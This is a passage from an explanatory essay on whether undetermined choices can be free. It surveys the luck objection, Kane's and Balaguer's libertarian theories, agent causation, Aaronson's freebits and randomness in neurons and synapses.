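| 10,000 | 9,091 | 90.9% |

The proportion keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Such a sequence would be extremely unlikely if Alice's choices had fixed probabilities, as coin tosses do, but if her choices have no probabilities, the sequence is neither likely nor unlikely.

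Physics may not supply the missing probability, because it may not assign a chance to everything people do. Buchak uses an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who holds that quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result *if* somebody carries out a certain measurement, but not the probability that the person will carry it out.

Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.2, and that Alice would have a 0.5 chance of lying if it rained and a 0.25 chance if it stayed dry. Her overall chance of lying would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. To deny that Alice has an overall chance of lying, Buchak must say that in at least one kind of weather Alice has no definite chance of lying. The same reasoning applies to every other physical event that has a chance. Buchak acknowledges that this may be difficult for people who think that decisions are ordinary physical events in the brain.

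Her criticism of the first premise is correct, because van Inwagen's story doesn't establish that undetermined choices have definite chances. But a libertarian gains little by denying that they do, because an event without a probability can be just as much outside anyone's control. Newton's equations give no probability for when the ball on Norton's dome will start to slide, and the ball doesn't control when it slides either. If Alice's choice had no probability, we would still want to know what made it up to her.

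### What "chance" means

Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* quotes the three steps in which van Inwagen summed up his worry in 2002. Indeterminism matters to free will only if free acts have to be undetermined. But when nothing determines an act, chance governs what the person does. And if chance governs what people do, they don't seem to have free will.

Laura Ekstrom objected in 2003 that the argument works only if "chance" means different things in its second and third steps. If a chance event is one whose probability was below 1, undetermined acts are matters of chance, but it isn't obvious that they are unfree. If a chance event is one that happens unpredictably and without intention or purpose, chance events plausibly aren't free acts. But Alice's undetermined choice could be fully intentional, so it need not be a matter of chance in this sense. In *On Freedom's Mystery*, van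 Woudenberg (2020) tries four meanings: unpredictable, lacking a determining cause, lacking control by an agent, and not intended by an agent. He concludes that the argument fails on all of them. The difficulty is clearest with the third meaning, because nobody will dispute that chance in that sense excludes free will, but the second step then merely asserts that people don't control their undetermined acts.

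Van Inwagen uses an example to connect low probability with lack of ability. A candidate for public office asks a friend to promise not to reveal a discreditable fact. The friend somehow knows that there is a 0.57 chance that he will stay silent. It seems that he can't honestly promise to do so. Van Inwagen explains this by saying that the friend isn't able to stay silent, since people can normally promise to do what they believe they are able to do.

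Christopher Franklin, who argues that all the main versions of the luck objection fail, points out that this friend is in an unusual position because nothing he does now will change the odds. Ordinarily, someone who wants to keep a secret can raise the chance of silence, perhaps to 1, by making a firm resolution. A simpler explanation of why the friend can't promise is that a promise assures other people, and he knows there is a 43 per cent chance he will let them down. Similarly, a basketball player who scores from 57 per cent of her free throws can't promise to score from the next one, even though she is able to.

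Franklin attributes much of the objection's appeal to a mistake about where the chance occurs. If Alice exercised her ability to tell the truth and still had an even chance of lying, she would hardly have that ability. On Franklin's view, whether she exercises it is undetermined, but once she does, the truth may follow with certainty. He gives a similar answer to Ishtiyaque Haji, who objects that people can't *ensure* what they will do if their acts are undetermined. To ensure a decision, Alice would have to do something earlier that made it certain. If that earlier act must also be free, she would have to ensure it by a still earlier one, and so on without end. Nobody could meet this requirement, whether or not determinism is true.

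### Clara's wager

Shabo thinks Ekstrom has answered a stronger claim than van Inwagen needs. In his view, van Inwagen needs only the claim that no act with a probability below 1 is in fact free, not that it is impossible for such an act to be free. To support this weaker claim, Shabo tells a story that avoids the words "chance" and "luck".

Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet. If she turns a key, a machine will light either a red lamp, which doubles her stake, or a white one, which loses it. The machine is truly random, so which lamp comes on isn't up to anyone. Clara doesn't know that scientists have put a device in her head. Half the time, the device activates and scrambles the signals in her deliberation, making her equally likely to accept or decline. The rest of the time, her own undisturbed deliberation also happens to make the two choices equally likely. She can accept or decline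 with the device active or inactive, so there are four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/4. In 1,632 replays, each should occur about 408 times.

When the device activates, Clara's acceptance is no more up to her than the red lamp is. When it stays off, Shabo argues, we can't point to anything that gives her more power over her choice. Her brain states just before the choice are equivalent in both cases, and so are the odds. So her ordinary undetermined acceptance is no more up to her than the lamp is.

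The obvious reply is that she acts on her own reasons only when the device is off. Shabo accepts this difference. But she has reasons both for accepting and for declining, and he thinks it doesn't follow that it is up to her which of them prevail.

A stronger reply is that the matching odds are a coincidence. If the scientists raised the prize, Clara's chance of accepting might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with the device off. It would stay at 0.5 with the device on, because the device makes her choices equally probable whatever the odds were before. Unlike the randomised choices, her ordinary ones respond to what she cares about, and this is a real form of control that the red lamp lacks.

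Shabo anticipates something like this and narrows the question. Once Clara's reasons have set her chance of accepting at 0.8, is it up to *her* whether she accepts? Her responsiveness to reasons doesn't clearly settle this. A deterministic Clara could respond to a bigger prize just as well, so libertarians can't use that responsiveness to explain what indeterminism adds.

### Two people alike until they choose

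Imagine two women who are exact duplicates, in identical surroundings, each wondering whether to steal a wallet. They have the same memories and desires, and they have had the same thoughts in the same order. At the same moment, one decides to steal and the other decides not to. Nothing about either woman before that moment explains the difference, so it seems to be just luck. If so, it is hard to see how we can blame the first woman for her decision.

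This objection is called the luck problem. Alfred Mele has done most to develop it, although he rejects its conclusion. He usually describes one agent in two possible worlds with the same past and laws. The argument depends only on there being a second way things could have gone, not on a long series of replays or a definite probability. Any libertarian who requires an open choice has to allow that second possibility.

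One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the women's desires account for the difference. The first woman's desire for money raised the probability that she would steal, and caused her to do so. The second woman's desire to act rightly also raised the probability of her decision not to steal, and caused it. However, both women had both desires, so the desire for money explains why the first woman stole but not why she stole when her duplicate, who wanted money just as much, did not.

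Franklin gives a better answer, which is that a lack of explanation isn't the same as a lack of control. The luck argument relies on a comparison between two women to reach a conclusion about each of them, and this step needs a defence. The difference between them may be luck even though each decided intentionally, for reasons she understood and accepted. If luck means only that nothing earlier explains the difference, libertarians can admit that there is luck and ask why it should excuse anyone.

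Mele's own answer is that people can be partly responsible for the probabilities they face. A woman who has often resisted temptation, for example, may have made herself less likely to steal. Her earliest free decisions can't have been shaped by previous ones in this way, but Mele notes that she made them as a small child, who bears only slight responsibility. Suppose a boy decides not to snatch a toy from his sister, though until then there was a chance that he would. It would be implausible to say that he deserves no credit at all. Over a lifetime, many such decisions could add up to much more responsibility.

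This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why the boy deserves any credit. If chance removes all responsibility for the first decision, the later ones have none to build on. Mele has to rely on the judgement that the boy deserves a little credit, and a critic who finds the luck argument convincing for adults may not share it.

### The disappearing agent

The philosopher Derk Pereboom has a different objection, which doesn't rely on duplicates. Suppose that Alice's moral reasons for telling the truth exactly balance her selfish reasons for lying, and that only events cause her decision, such as her having these reasons and thinking about them. After all these events have occurred, she is still equally likely to make either decision. Something has to settle which one she makes, but she has already contributed everything she can, so Pereboom says that the agent disappears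 at the crucial moment.

The objection depends on what "settle" means. If it means making the decision certain beforehand, then nothing settles any undetermined decision, and Pereboom has only assumed that control requires certainty. If it means resolving an open question, Alice does that by deciding, because until then it was open whether she would lie.

Pereboom can answer that her deciding is just one more event, which her reasons might or might not have caused. This has some force, because when we say that Alice settled the question, we seem to mean more than that events in her mind had an even chance of producing this result and did produce it. But the same complaint applies under determinism. If Alice doesn't settle the question when only events cause her decision, she still doesn't settle it when those events make her decision certain. Pereboom doesn't think that determined people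 have the free will that responsibility requires either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people could have free will only if they caused their decisions directly, and not just through events in their minds, and that the evidence is against anyone doing so. Some libertarians have built theories around that kind of causation.

### The glass table

Robert Kane, one of the best-known libertarians about free will, answers the luck objection with an everyday case. A man brings his fist down on a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it. It is undetermined whether the glass will break, and it does. Nobody would accept "it was only chance" as an excuse, because the man was trying to break the table and his blow caused it to break.

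Making the damage more likely isn't enough to make the blow responsible for it. Moore repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which two gunmen fire at a vase, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting it. Together they have a 75 per cent chance of breaking it. The first gunman hits the vase and the second misses. The second gunman's shot made the vase more likely to break, but only the first gunman's shot broke it. So an undetermined event can have a definite cause, and we can often tell which of several possible causes produced it.

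These cases refute the general claim that people can't be responsible for anything that might not have happened, but they don't show that chance gives anyone more control. Suppose one man's blow has a 0.7 chance of breaking his glass table, while another man's blow is certain to break his. If both tables break, both men are responsible. But the second man had more control over whether his table would break, because the first man's table could have survived despite everything he did.

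We also assume that the man struck the table freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he is responsible for the result because he is responsible for the effort. If we move the chance back into his decision to strike, the example no longer explains why he is responsible. There may be no earlier free effort whose success would make the decision his. Franklin avoids putting chance between an effort and its result, so he can't use the table as a model of a free decision. He needs to show that a person can control an undetermined decision without first having controlled something else.

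Libertarians also have to show that the indeterminism adds something. On a compatibilist account, a decision is free when the right reasons cause it in the right way. If libertarians change this account only by making those causes probabilistic, they must explain why the agent now has more control. Franklin, Ekstrom and Kane answer that the agent can now do otherwise. Kane calls this dual control, because the agent can exercise it in either of two ways.

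An open future can't be enough for dual control. The glass might have survived the blow, but the man could not choose whether a blow that hard would break it. Alice's case is better because if she had lied, she would have done so intentionally and for her own reasons. Her reasons and intentions make what she does in either future an exercise of her agency, while the indeterminism only keeps both futures possible.

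Whether indeterminism is worth having depends on whether the Consequence Argument is sound. If it is, Alice's deterministic twin could never have lied, and indeterminism removes an obstacle to Alice's freedom that her twin still faces. If compatibilists are right, the twin was already able to lie in every sense that matters and told the truth because she cared about it. In that case, the agent with a 0.7 chance of telling the truth would be no freer than the twin, though she would lie in about 300 of 1,000 replays.

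## How libertarians try to turn chance into free choice

Randomness can leave two futures open to someone without giving her any control over which one occurs. Libertarians therefore have to explain where chance enters the process of deciding, and what it gives an agent that she would lack if her choices were determined. Some place it early, in the thoughts that come to mind while a person deliberates. Others place it in the decision itself. Still others deny that a free choice has to be either determined or random.

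### Chance before the decision

In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, an 1884 lecture to Harvard divinity students, William James complained that people reject chance without examining it, taking it to be "barefaced crazy unreason". For James, chance is a negative notion, meaning only that nothing else guaranteed what happened.

James's example was his own walk home, by Divinity Avenue or by Oxford Street. Suppose he takes Divinity Avenue. The powers that govern the universe then wipe out ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall, and this time, with everything else the same, he takes Oxford Street. James asked whether anyone looking at the two universes from outside could tell which was the impossible one. Either walk would look sensible, so an undetermined choice need not look like madness.

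Doyle (2010), in *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, credits James with the first two-stage theory of free will, in which chance supplies the options and the person's character, values and feelings then settle which one she takes. James gave some support for this reading in 1880, when he compared new ideas to the chance variations in Darwin's theory of evolution and called them "accidental out-births" of an unstable brain, which the mind can later keep or discard. But the walk home doesn't fit the theory, because once both streets have occurred to James, his character and feelings should send him down the same one every time he is put back at the door, and he supposes that they might not. In this example, at least, chance affects the choice itself, not only the options. Bromhall thinks James's main target was logical determinism, which starts from truths about the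 future, rather than causal determinism.

The clearest early version comes from Dennett, a compatibilist who tried to build the best libertarian theory he could in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978). He begins with what he calls a cheap trick, in which a woman answers simple yes-or-no questions on a machine with both buttons and pedals. Once a minute, the random decay of a piece of radium determines which she must use. A physicist who knew everything about her still couldn't predict whether her hand or her foot would move next, but anyone can predict that she will answer "yes" when asked whether fish swim. So behaviour can be undetermined and still make complete sense, and Dennett concludes that Ayer and Hobart were wrong to think that free will requires determinism.

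Moving the randomness inside the head doesn't help libertarians much if it affects only trivial choices. Perhaps pure chance settles which of several hundred identical soup cans a shopper reaches for. Nobody would care about that freedom if she had none in choosing whether to buy the can or steal it.

Dennett's better suggestion draws on the poet Paul Valéry, who said that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. When someone faces an important decision, something in her produces relevant thoughts, and which ones it produces may be partly undetermined. Suppose Jones has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. Six considerations occur to her, and she calls Swarthmore to accept. Just after the call she thinks of a seventh, which would have led her to choose Chicago if she had thought of it in time.

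Suppose that the seventh thought had a 0.3 chance of arriving in time, and that she would have acted on it whenever it did.

| What occurs to Jones during the week | Probability at the start of the week | Her choice | Probability of that choice once she has finished thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven considerations | 0.3 | Chicago | 1 |
| Only the first six | 0.7 | Swarthmore | 1 |

A thousand replays from the start of the week would end in Chicago about 300 times. Replays from the end of the week, just before she picks up the telephone, would all end the same way. Her choice follows from her reasons, given what has occurred to her, yet nothing before that week determined it. The luck argument is usually aimed at a moment when someone has all her reasons and might still do either thing, but she never faces such a moment.

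Jones can also improve her odds of having the thought by spending longer on the problem. If the thought has a 0.3 chance of occurring to her on each day she spends on it, its chance over five days is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

Alfred Mele worked out a more careful version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows chance to affect only whether certain beliefs come to mind, namely those whose arrival the person wouldn't control even if determinism were true. The chance therefore takes away almost none of her control. It also gives her what Mele calls *ultimate control*, which requires that things entirely outside her were never enough, at any time before her decision, to bring that decision about. Jones's deterministic twin lacks this, because the state of the world a century before her birth was already enough. Nothing was enough to settle Jones's decision until the seventh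 thought did or didn't come, and by then what settled it included her own beliefs and values.

But the arrival of the thought isn't up to Jones. If it also isn't up to her that she will choose Chicago should the thought arrive, then by the transfer rule her choice of Chicago isn't up to her either. She can be free on Mele's theory only if that rule is wrong, and it is the rule incompatibilists mainly rely on to argue that determinism rules out free will. A defender of Mele can object to determinism on different grounds, that it makes things outside us the complete source of what we do, and Mele's condition does meet that objection. But the condition is easy to satisfy. Suppose the thought never comes to Jones unaided, and a friend mentions it only if a quantum coin lands heads. In this case too, nothing outside Jones a century ago was sufficient for her choice, yet it is hard to believe that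 the friend's coin made her any freer.

Laura Ekstrom once placed the chance slightly later, when an agent forms a preference after critical reflection. She counted forming a preference as something the agent does, which makes it a better place for the chance than a thought that simply occurs to the agent. She has since criticised that account and now places the chance in the decision.

### True and pseudo-random sources

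Dennett saw that his model doesn't need true randomness. A deterministic process could determine which thoughts occur to Jones, as long as it didn't depend on their merits. For example, the Mersenne Twister, a pseudorandom number generator, could produce a number between 0 and 1, and Jones would have the seventh thought whenever the number was below 0.3. She would reason as well as before, and neither she nor anyone who knew her would notice a difference.

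Aaronson makes the same point with a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei. He thinks that if the robot had free will, it would still have it after somebody replaced the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation and left everything else alone.

A libertarian should answer that the robot might well lose its free choice if a simulation replaced the nuclei. The Consequence Argument would then apply, as it doesn't with the nuclei, because the seed, the rest of the earlier state and the laws would together entail what the robot does. It also matters when the seed was set. If a truly random event set it on Monday morning, Jones's choice was open until then and settled afterward, just as if somebody had printed a tape of random digits that day.

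This answer is consistent, because incompatibilists never claimed that freedom is visible in behaviour. Aaronson's question is forceful partly because few people think the robot was free in the first place. But the answer makes Jones's freedom depend on a fact about her brain that makes no difference to how well she thinks, what she cares about or how she responds to reasons. She differs from a twin with a pseudo-random source only in that nothing long ago had already settled her choice. Incompatibilists consider this difference very important, but compatibilists think it doesn't matter at all.

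The Information Philosopher website's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?* laments that libertarians, led by Robert Kane, largely ignored Dennett's proposal. They had reason to, because most of them want a person to be able to go either way after she has finished deliberating, and Dennett's model leaves her no alternatives at that point.

### Kane's divided will

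Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She believes she ought to stop and get help, but she also badly wants to reach the meeting. In Kane's account, she tries to resist the temptation to hurry on. Her effort has no definite strength, much as a particle doesn't have both a definite position and a definite momentum, so it is undetermined whether she will succeed.

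Kane adds conditions meant to make either outcome the chooser's own. She must choose for a reason she recognises, without coercion or compulsion, and she must have another choice open to her that would also meet the conditions. In choosing, she also makes one of her reasons the one she most wants to act on. Kane calls such choices self-forming because they shape the chooser's character. That character may determine much of what she does later, but she is still *ultimately responsible* for it, in Kane's terms, provided that her own undetermined choices helped to form it.

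This would be a real difference between the businesswoman and a deterministic twin. The twin's character may be equally admirable, but conditions in place before she was born guaranteed it. Some of the causes of the businesswoman's character were her own choices, which nothing guaranteed.

Kane first replied to the luck argument that if efforts are indefinite, two duplicates can't make *exactly* the same effort, so they can't be compared as the argument requires. This doesn't seem to help. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji point out that even if the duplicates are only as alike as the indefiniteness permits, the difference in their choices is no easier to explain.

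Kane's other reply used the example of a man who tries to shatter a glass table and succeeds. If the businesswoman stops to help, she too has succeeded at something she was trying to do. But if she hurries on, she has failed at it, and her selfish choice begins to look like an accident. Kane therefore proposed that she is trying to make both the moral choice and the selfish one at the same time, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

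The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear what it would mean to try to make one particular choice, as opposed to trying to make up one's mind, and that trying for two incompatible things at once seems irrational. The second objection isn't very damaging, since someone can sensibly apply for two jobs when she can take only one.

A deeper problem is whether the efforts themselves are free, as we assumed the man's blow to the table was. If the businesswoman's efforts merely happened in her, succeeding at one of them would not make her choice free. Kane accepts this, and says that people are responsible for their efforts because their earlier free choices shaped the characters from which the efforts come. But a person's first free choice can't be explained this way, because there were no earlier ones to shape their character. For that choice, Kane appeals to the agent's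 endorsement of the result once she has chosen, but whether she acted freely can't depend on how she feels about it afterwards. He needs at least one act that is free without getting its freedom from an earlier free effort. If he could explain that act, he could explain the businesswoman's decision in the same way, without appealing to her efforts.

### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer's theory doesn't include the efforts. Moore illustrates it with Pablo, who can't decide whether to go out to a bar or stay at home. The options seem about equally good to him, and he decides to stay at home while still feeling torn. Balaguer calls this a *torn decision*. He thinks it is free only if Pablo made it and nothing earlier predetermined it.

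Balaguer argues that the second requirement supports the first, though critics usually treat it as a threat. Pablo's decision was a conscious act, and he had his own reasons for both options. If his choice was undetermined right up to that act, then no forgotten habit or slight imbalance in his brain had already settled it. Pablo's own conscious decision settled which option he chose.

Pablo's deterministic twin feels just as torn, but some earlier fact he never noticed, perhaps that he was a little more tired than he realised, had made it certain that he would stay in. The question seemed open to both of them when they decided it, but it was actually open only for Pablo. This is an intelligible benefit that only indeterminism can provide.

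Balaguer accepts that quantum events in Pablo's brain settle what he does, and says that Pablo's decision *is* those events. Moore's main objection is that this gives Pablo only the control that a tossed coin has over how it lands. The coin produces the result, but it can't steer itself towards heads. Kane similarly worries that even if "neural coin tosses" are part of the decision, Pablo has no control over how they come out.

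In Balaguer's defence, Pablo's reasons narrowed his evening to these two possibilities, whereas a coin has no view of its options and no reasons for either. Moore's demand may also be impossible to meet. If Pablo has to steer his decision as well as make it, the steering is another thing he does, and we can ask whether he steered that too.

Moore's sharper objection is that libertarians can hardly accept from Balaguer an argument they reject from compatibilists. Compatibilists say that a determined person is in control because the causes of her act run through her own reasons, and libertarians answer that being a link in the causal chain isn't enough. Balaguer can only reply that the chain leading to the twin's act goes back to before his birth, while Pablo's doesn't. That is true, but it concerns where the act came from, and Moore was asking what Pablo could do about it.

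(Moore also asks *which* feature of the brain events does the causing. Slippers that are both mauve and fleecy keep feet warm because they are fleecy. Pablo's brain events may likewise have their effects because of their physical properties, and not because they are a decision. But anyone who thinks that decisions are brain events has to deal with this, including compatibilists, so it isn't a special problem about chance.)

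The theory also oddly places this kind of freedom in torn decisions, where a person's reasons give her the least guidance. When her reasons clearly favour one side, chance would only add the possibility of acting against her better judgement. Torn decisions can still matter far more than the choice of a soup can, as the businesswoman's does.

### Neither determined nor random

Many critics of Kane and Balaguer assume that whatever is not determined is random. David Wiggins, whose work prompted Dennett's essay, pointed out that logic guarantees only that every event is either determined or undetermined, not that undetermined events are random. "Random" also suggests that an event is pointless or arbitrary, which makes people unwilling to take responsibility for a random act. Wiggins thought that a person's undetermined acts might still form a pattern that makes sense as the conduct of someone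 with lasting aims.

The assumption also fails if "random" means "having a definite probability", since the ball on Norton's dome has no definite probability of sliding at any given moment. So "undetermined" doesn't imply "random" in either sense. Libertarians still have to say what an undetermined choice could be if it isn't random, and the ball doesn't seem a promising model for free choice.

One proposal is that a free act needs no cause. Carl Ginet holds that what makes an event an action is that it feels to the person as if she were directly making it happen. But he allows that somebody could produce an event with this feel by stimulating her brain when she had no wish or intention to act. That event would hardly be her doing, so her control can't consist in the feeling.

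### Agent causation

A more popular proposal is that free choices have a special kind of cause. We normally explain one event by another, as when a lightning strike explains a fire. According to *agent-causal* theories, the person herself causes her decision, and this is not shorthand for saying that events in her mind caused it. Nothing causes her to cause it. Thomas Reid held such a view in the eighteenth century, and Timothy O'Connor, Randolph Clarke and Helen Steward have defended versions of it more recently.

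Libertarians disagree about how reasons explain a decision. For O'Connor, the agent alone causes her intention to act. A desire explains her decision if she already had the desire and her intention is to act *in order to satisfy it*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects by comparing the desire to a drought before a brush fire. The drought helps explain why lightning started the fire because the dryness helped bring the fire about. Nobody would accept the drought as an explanation if it had contributed nothing and the fire merely had some feature that matched it.

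Clarke avoids this by letting both the agent and her reasons cause the decision. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie. There is some chance that his reasons for honesty will cause him to tell the truth, and some chance that his reasons for lying will cause him to lie. The laws of nature also ensure that neither decision occurs unless Leo causes it. His reasons therefore influence him as they ordinarily would, both options are open, and Leo determines which he takes. Steward goes further and treats people, events and facts as causes of equal standing. On such views, a person's causing something is no more peculiar than water's causing sugar to dissolve.

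That makes agent causation less mysterious, but also less special. If every substance is a cause in this sense, then an electron may be an undetermined cause of what it does, and hardly anyone thinks electrons have free will. Leo would have to differ from the electron by acting for a purpose, but Kane's and Balaguer's agents do that too.

The luck argument also applies here, since a duplicate of Leo might have caused a lie. Defenders reply that the two men differ in how each exercised his free will, not in luck. This reply works if causing one's own decision in this way amounts to controlling it. Unlike Kane, an agent-causal theorist can at least say what Leo has that a deterministic twin lacks: he starts something himself instead of passing on influences that started elsewhere.

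Derk Pereboom agrees that agent causation would give people free will, if it existed. He objects that it would have to fit what physics predicts about our bodies, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose each possible choice in a large class has a physical component in the brain with a probability of 0.32 under the laws of physics. In 10,000 cases, we should expect the component to occur about 3,200 times, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47. The total has about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 3,109 and 3,291.

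Now suppose that free agents, and not the laws, settle whether each of these choices occurs. Why should their total fall in that range? If they made the choice 3,500 times, they would be more than six standard deviations out, which has a probability of less than one in a billion under the laws. Either the probabilities of physics fail wherever people choose freely, and we have no evidence that they do, or thousands of independent agents happen to hit the physicists' number. (In a deterministic world it would be worse, because every free choice would have to coincide with the one that the laws required.)

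The best answer is to deny that there are two independent processes that need to agree. In Clarke's picture, the 0.32 can be the chance that an agent with these reasons will cause this decision. Similarly, insurers can predict roughly how many drivers will make a claim next year without any coincidence, because the drivers' own behaviour produces the figures.

This removes the coincidence, but also any sign of the agent's special contribution. Imagine a second Leo whose reasons cause his decisions with the same probabilities but who has no agent-causal power. The two would behave alike in every series of replays, and no measurement of their brains could tell them apart. Pereboom has argued that real agent causation would have to escape the laws of nature altogether. If he is right, physics counts against the theory. Clarke disputes this, and if his view is correct, physics is evidence neither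 for nor against the theory, so we would need some other reason to believe that the first Leo has anything the second lacks.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Pereboom's objection depends on free choices having definite physical probabilities. Aaronson thinks that no choice with such a probability could be free, and he dismisses Kane's and Balaguer's use of quantum chance as "a sorry and pathetic 'free will'" governed by statistical laws. But he doesn't conclude that free will is incoherent. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, he calls the step from "not determined" to "random" a fallacy, because a random event has a probability and an undetermined event need not have one.

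Programmers often rely on the distinction. If a program crashes whenever its random-number generator returns 3456, and there are 10,000 equally likely numbers, it will crash about once in 10,000 runs, and its owners may decide to tolerate that. If it crashes whenever the *user* types 3456, nobody can say how often that will happen, and some customer may never type any other number.

Economists call uncertainty that can't be quantified *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Aaronson illustrates the difference in his essay on free will. Almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now, but people don't agree on the odds that humans will make contact with an alien civilisation within 500 years.

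A student at the lecture objected that one could always find the probabilities of a free choice by repeating it many times and counting the outcomes. Aaronson replied that in real life there are no repeated trials. Buchak's sequence is a better answer, because it shows that even endless replays might not yield a probability if the proportion of lies never settles.

### Freebits

Quantum mechanics supplies a probability for every measurement on a system whose state is known, so Aaronson looks for Knightian uncertainty in the starting state of the universe, which no known law fixes. His proposal uses *qubits*, the simplest quantum systems, such as the polarisation of a single photon. No physical procedure can copy an unknown quantum state (the *no-cloning theorem*), and measuring the state generally disturbs it. A predictor therefore can't read an unknown qubit in someone's brain and leave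 it unchanged.

A *freebit* is a qubit about which even the fullest possible physical description leaves Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the photons in a beam show a slight, drifting bias that nobody can explain. If the cause turns out to be a laser in the next room, they aren't freebits, because someone could have measured the laser and worked out the odds. A freebit's history has to run back to the early universe without passing through any large object that someone could have measured in this way.

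In Aaronson's picture, some of these qubits reach the brain, and chaotic processes there magnify their effects until they influence a decision. The decision would then be less predictable than the decay of a radioactive atom, because no machine could calculate even the decision's probability. One possible carrier is the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Aaronson sees two problems with it. Something would have to preserve the qubits through those first 380,000 years, and a person shielded from the radiation in a deep mine would apparently lose her freedom while she was there. Magnifying a freebit also uses it up, and the observable universe can hold only about 10¹²² bits, so the number of free decisions would be finite.

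This answer to the Consequence Argument has a gap. Aaronson says the universe had some particular quantum state at the Big Bang. If so, that state and the laws fixed the probabilities of everything that followed, whether or not anyone could learn them, and a replay from the same state would have the same probabilities. Freebits limit what anyone can know in advance, but they don't by themselves make anything less determined.

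Aaronson fills the gap with a much stranger idea, which he takes from Hoefer and the physicist Cristi Stoica. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so perhaps certain photons were in certain states yesterday *because* somebody was going to eat tuna casserole today. He allows this only for microscopic facts that have left no trace in anything larger, so nobody today can affect whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone. To prevent causal loops, he also forbids any such fact from causing something later. But our choices might help to select the real microscopic past from many possible ones. If so, the premise that nobody has any choice about the complete state of the distant past would be false. Few philosophers on either side of the debate would give up that premise so readily, and Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the whole picture.

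Its great merit, in his view, is that it could turn out to be wrong. Any of these discoveries would refute it:

- a machine that predicted people's choices, or just the probabilities of their choices, as well as physicists predict the decay of atoms, without harming the people;
- proof that every quantum state that matters to a decision can be traced to some larger object that one could have measured beforehand;
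- evidence that microscopic events take too long to affect what the brain does (ten seconds would be acceptable, he suggests, and a year would not), or that they leave other traces from which a machine could forecast the decision;
- a simple and complete description of the universe's starting state.

Critics have mostly attacked the decision to study prediction at all. Why Evolution Is True's *A computer scientist finds the question of free will uninteresting* (2019) objects that Aaronson has replaced the question of determinism with a different one. Aaronson answers, in a passage quoted there, that determinism is only a matter of how we describe the world, but whether anyone could predict what a person will do without harming that person is a matter of fact. He is right about prediction but wrong about determinism, because a deterministic world and a random one differ in what a replay could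 produce, even if we can't observe which one we live in.

Unpredictability alone is not enough for freedom, and Aaronson doesn't say that it is. When a reader of his blog asked whether a dog would have free will too, he pointed to what he calls the gerbil objection, in which a computer program takes its random inputs from a gerbil moving about in a box. If nobody can assign probabilities to the gerbil's movements, nobody can assign them to the program's behavior either, but the gerbil doesn't make the program free. Aaronson answers that one could replace the gerbil with an ordinary random-number generator and leave the program's reasoning intact. He considers it an open question whether anyone could separate a brain from its sources of uncertainty so cleanly.

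Even if nobody could, it is hard to see what a person with freebits would gain over her twin. She has no more control over a freebit's value than over the decay of an atom, unless we accept that her choice selects that value backward in time. Aaronson also claims that freedom at least requires unpredictability. If a machine in another room could write down everything she was going to do, or even the exact odds, he doesn't see why we would still call her free. But we already predict some choices with near certainty. If a woman's friends all know that she will refuse a bribe, and one of them writes down the prediction the day before, most people would still say that she refused it freely.

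## Whether chance affects decisions in the brain

Mele, Kane and Balaguer describe agents whose decisions depend partly on chance. For people to be such agents, some events in their brains would have to be truly random, not just too complicated to follow. The randomness would have to affect either which thoughts come to mind or the decision itself. It would also have to be large enough to change what a person chooses, so randomness that only made a finger move a millisecond sooner would not support the libertarian view.

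Brains are noisy, but neuroscientists often use "noise" for any variation they can't trace to the stimulus or the task, which can include the effects of a bad night's sleep as well as the jostling of molecules. Two trials that look the same to an experimenter never start from exactly the same state, so different results don't show that an exact replay of either trial could have come out differently.

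### Ion channels and synapses

A neuron sends signals as electrical impulses, each about a millisecond long. These impulses depend on *ion channels*, proteins in the cell's membrane that open to let ions (charged atoms) through. A channel snaps open and shut at irregular moments because the molecules around it jostle it. An open channel typically passes about 10,000 ions in a millisecond.

Suppose a small patch of membrane has 100 channels, each open a tenth of the time and independently of the others. On average 10 are open, with a standard deviation of 3, or 30 per cent of the average. With 10,000 channels, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30, or 3 per cent. Channel noise therefore matters most where there are few channels, as in very thin fibres, or when a cell is close to firing. According to *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht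 and Phillips, 2012), the timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, and fluctuations in the number of open channels may account for this.

Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are even less reliable. When an impulse arrives, a synapse may release a packet of chemical transmitter or do nothing. The probability of release ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others, and it is below 0.5 at many synapses in the cerebral cortex. If an impulse reaches 20 synapses that each have a release probability of 0.3, six will release transmitter on average, but more than a fifth of the time fewer than four or more than eight will.

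We can't tell from these probabilities whether the noise is truly random. Its immediate source is the motion of molecules in warm water, which is deterministic in classical physics, so the noise could be merely chaotic, like the path of Hoefer's billiard ball. It would be truly random only if it depended on truly random events, and on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, many such events happen at the scale of molecules.

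### From molecules to a coin toss

The physicists Albrecht and Phillips argue that quantum uncertainty dominates the motion of molecules in water. They treat the molecules as billiard balls. In quantum mechanics, a ball can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so there is always some uncertainty about where it will strike the next one. Each collision multiplies that uncertainty by 1 + 2*l*/*r*, where *r* is the ball's radius and *l* is the average distance between collisions.

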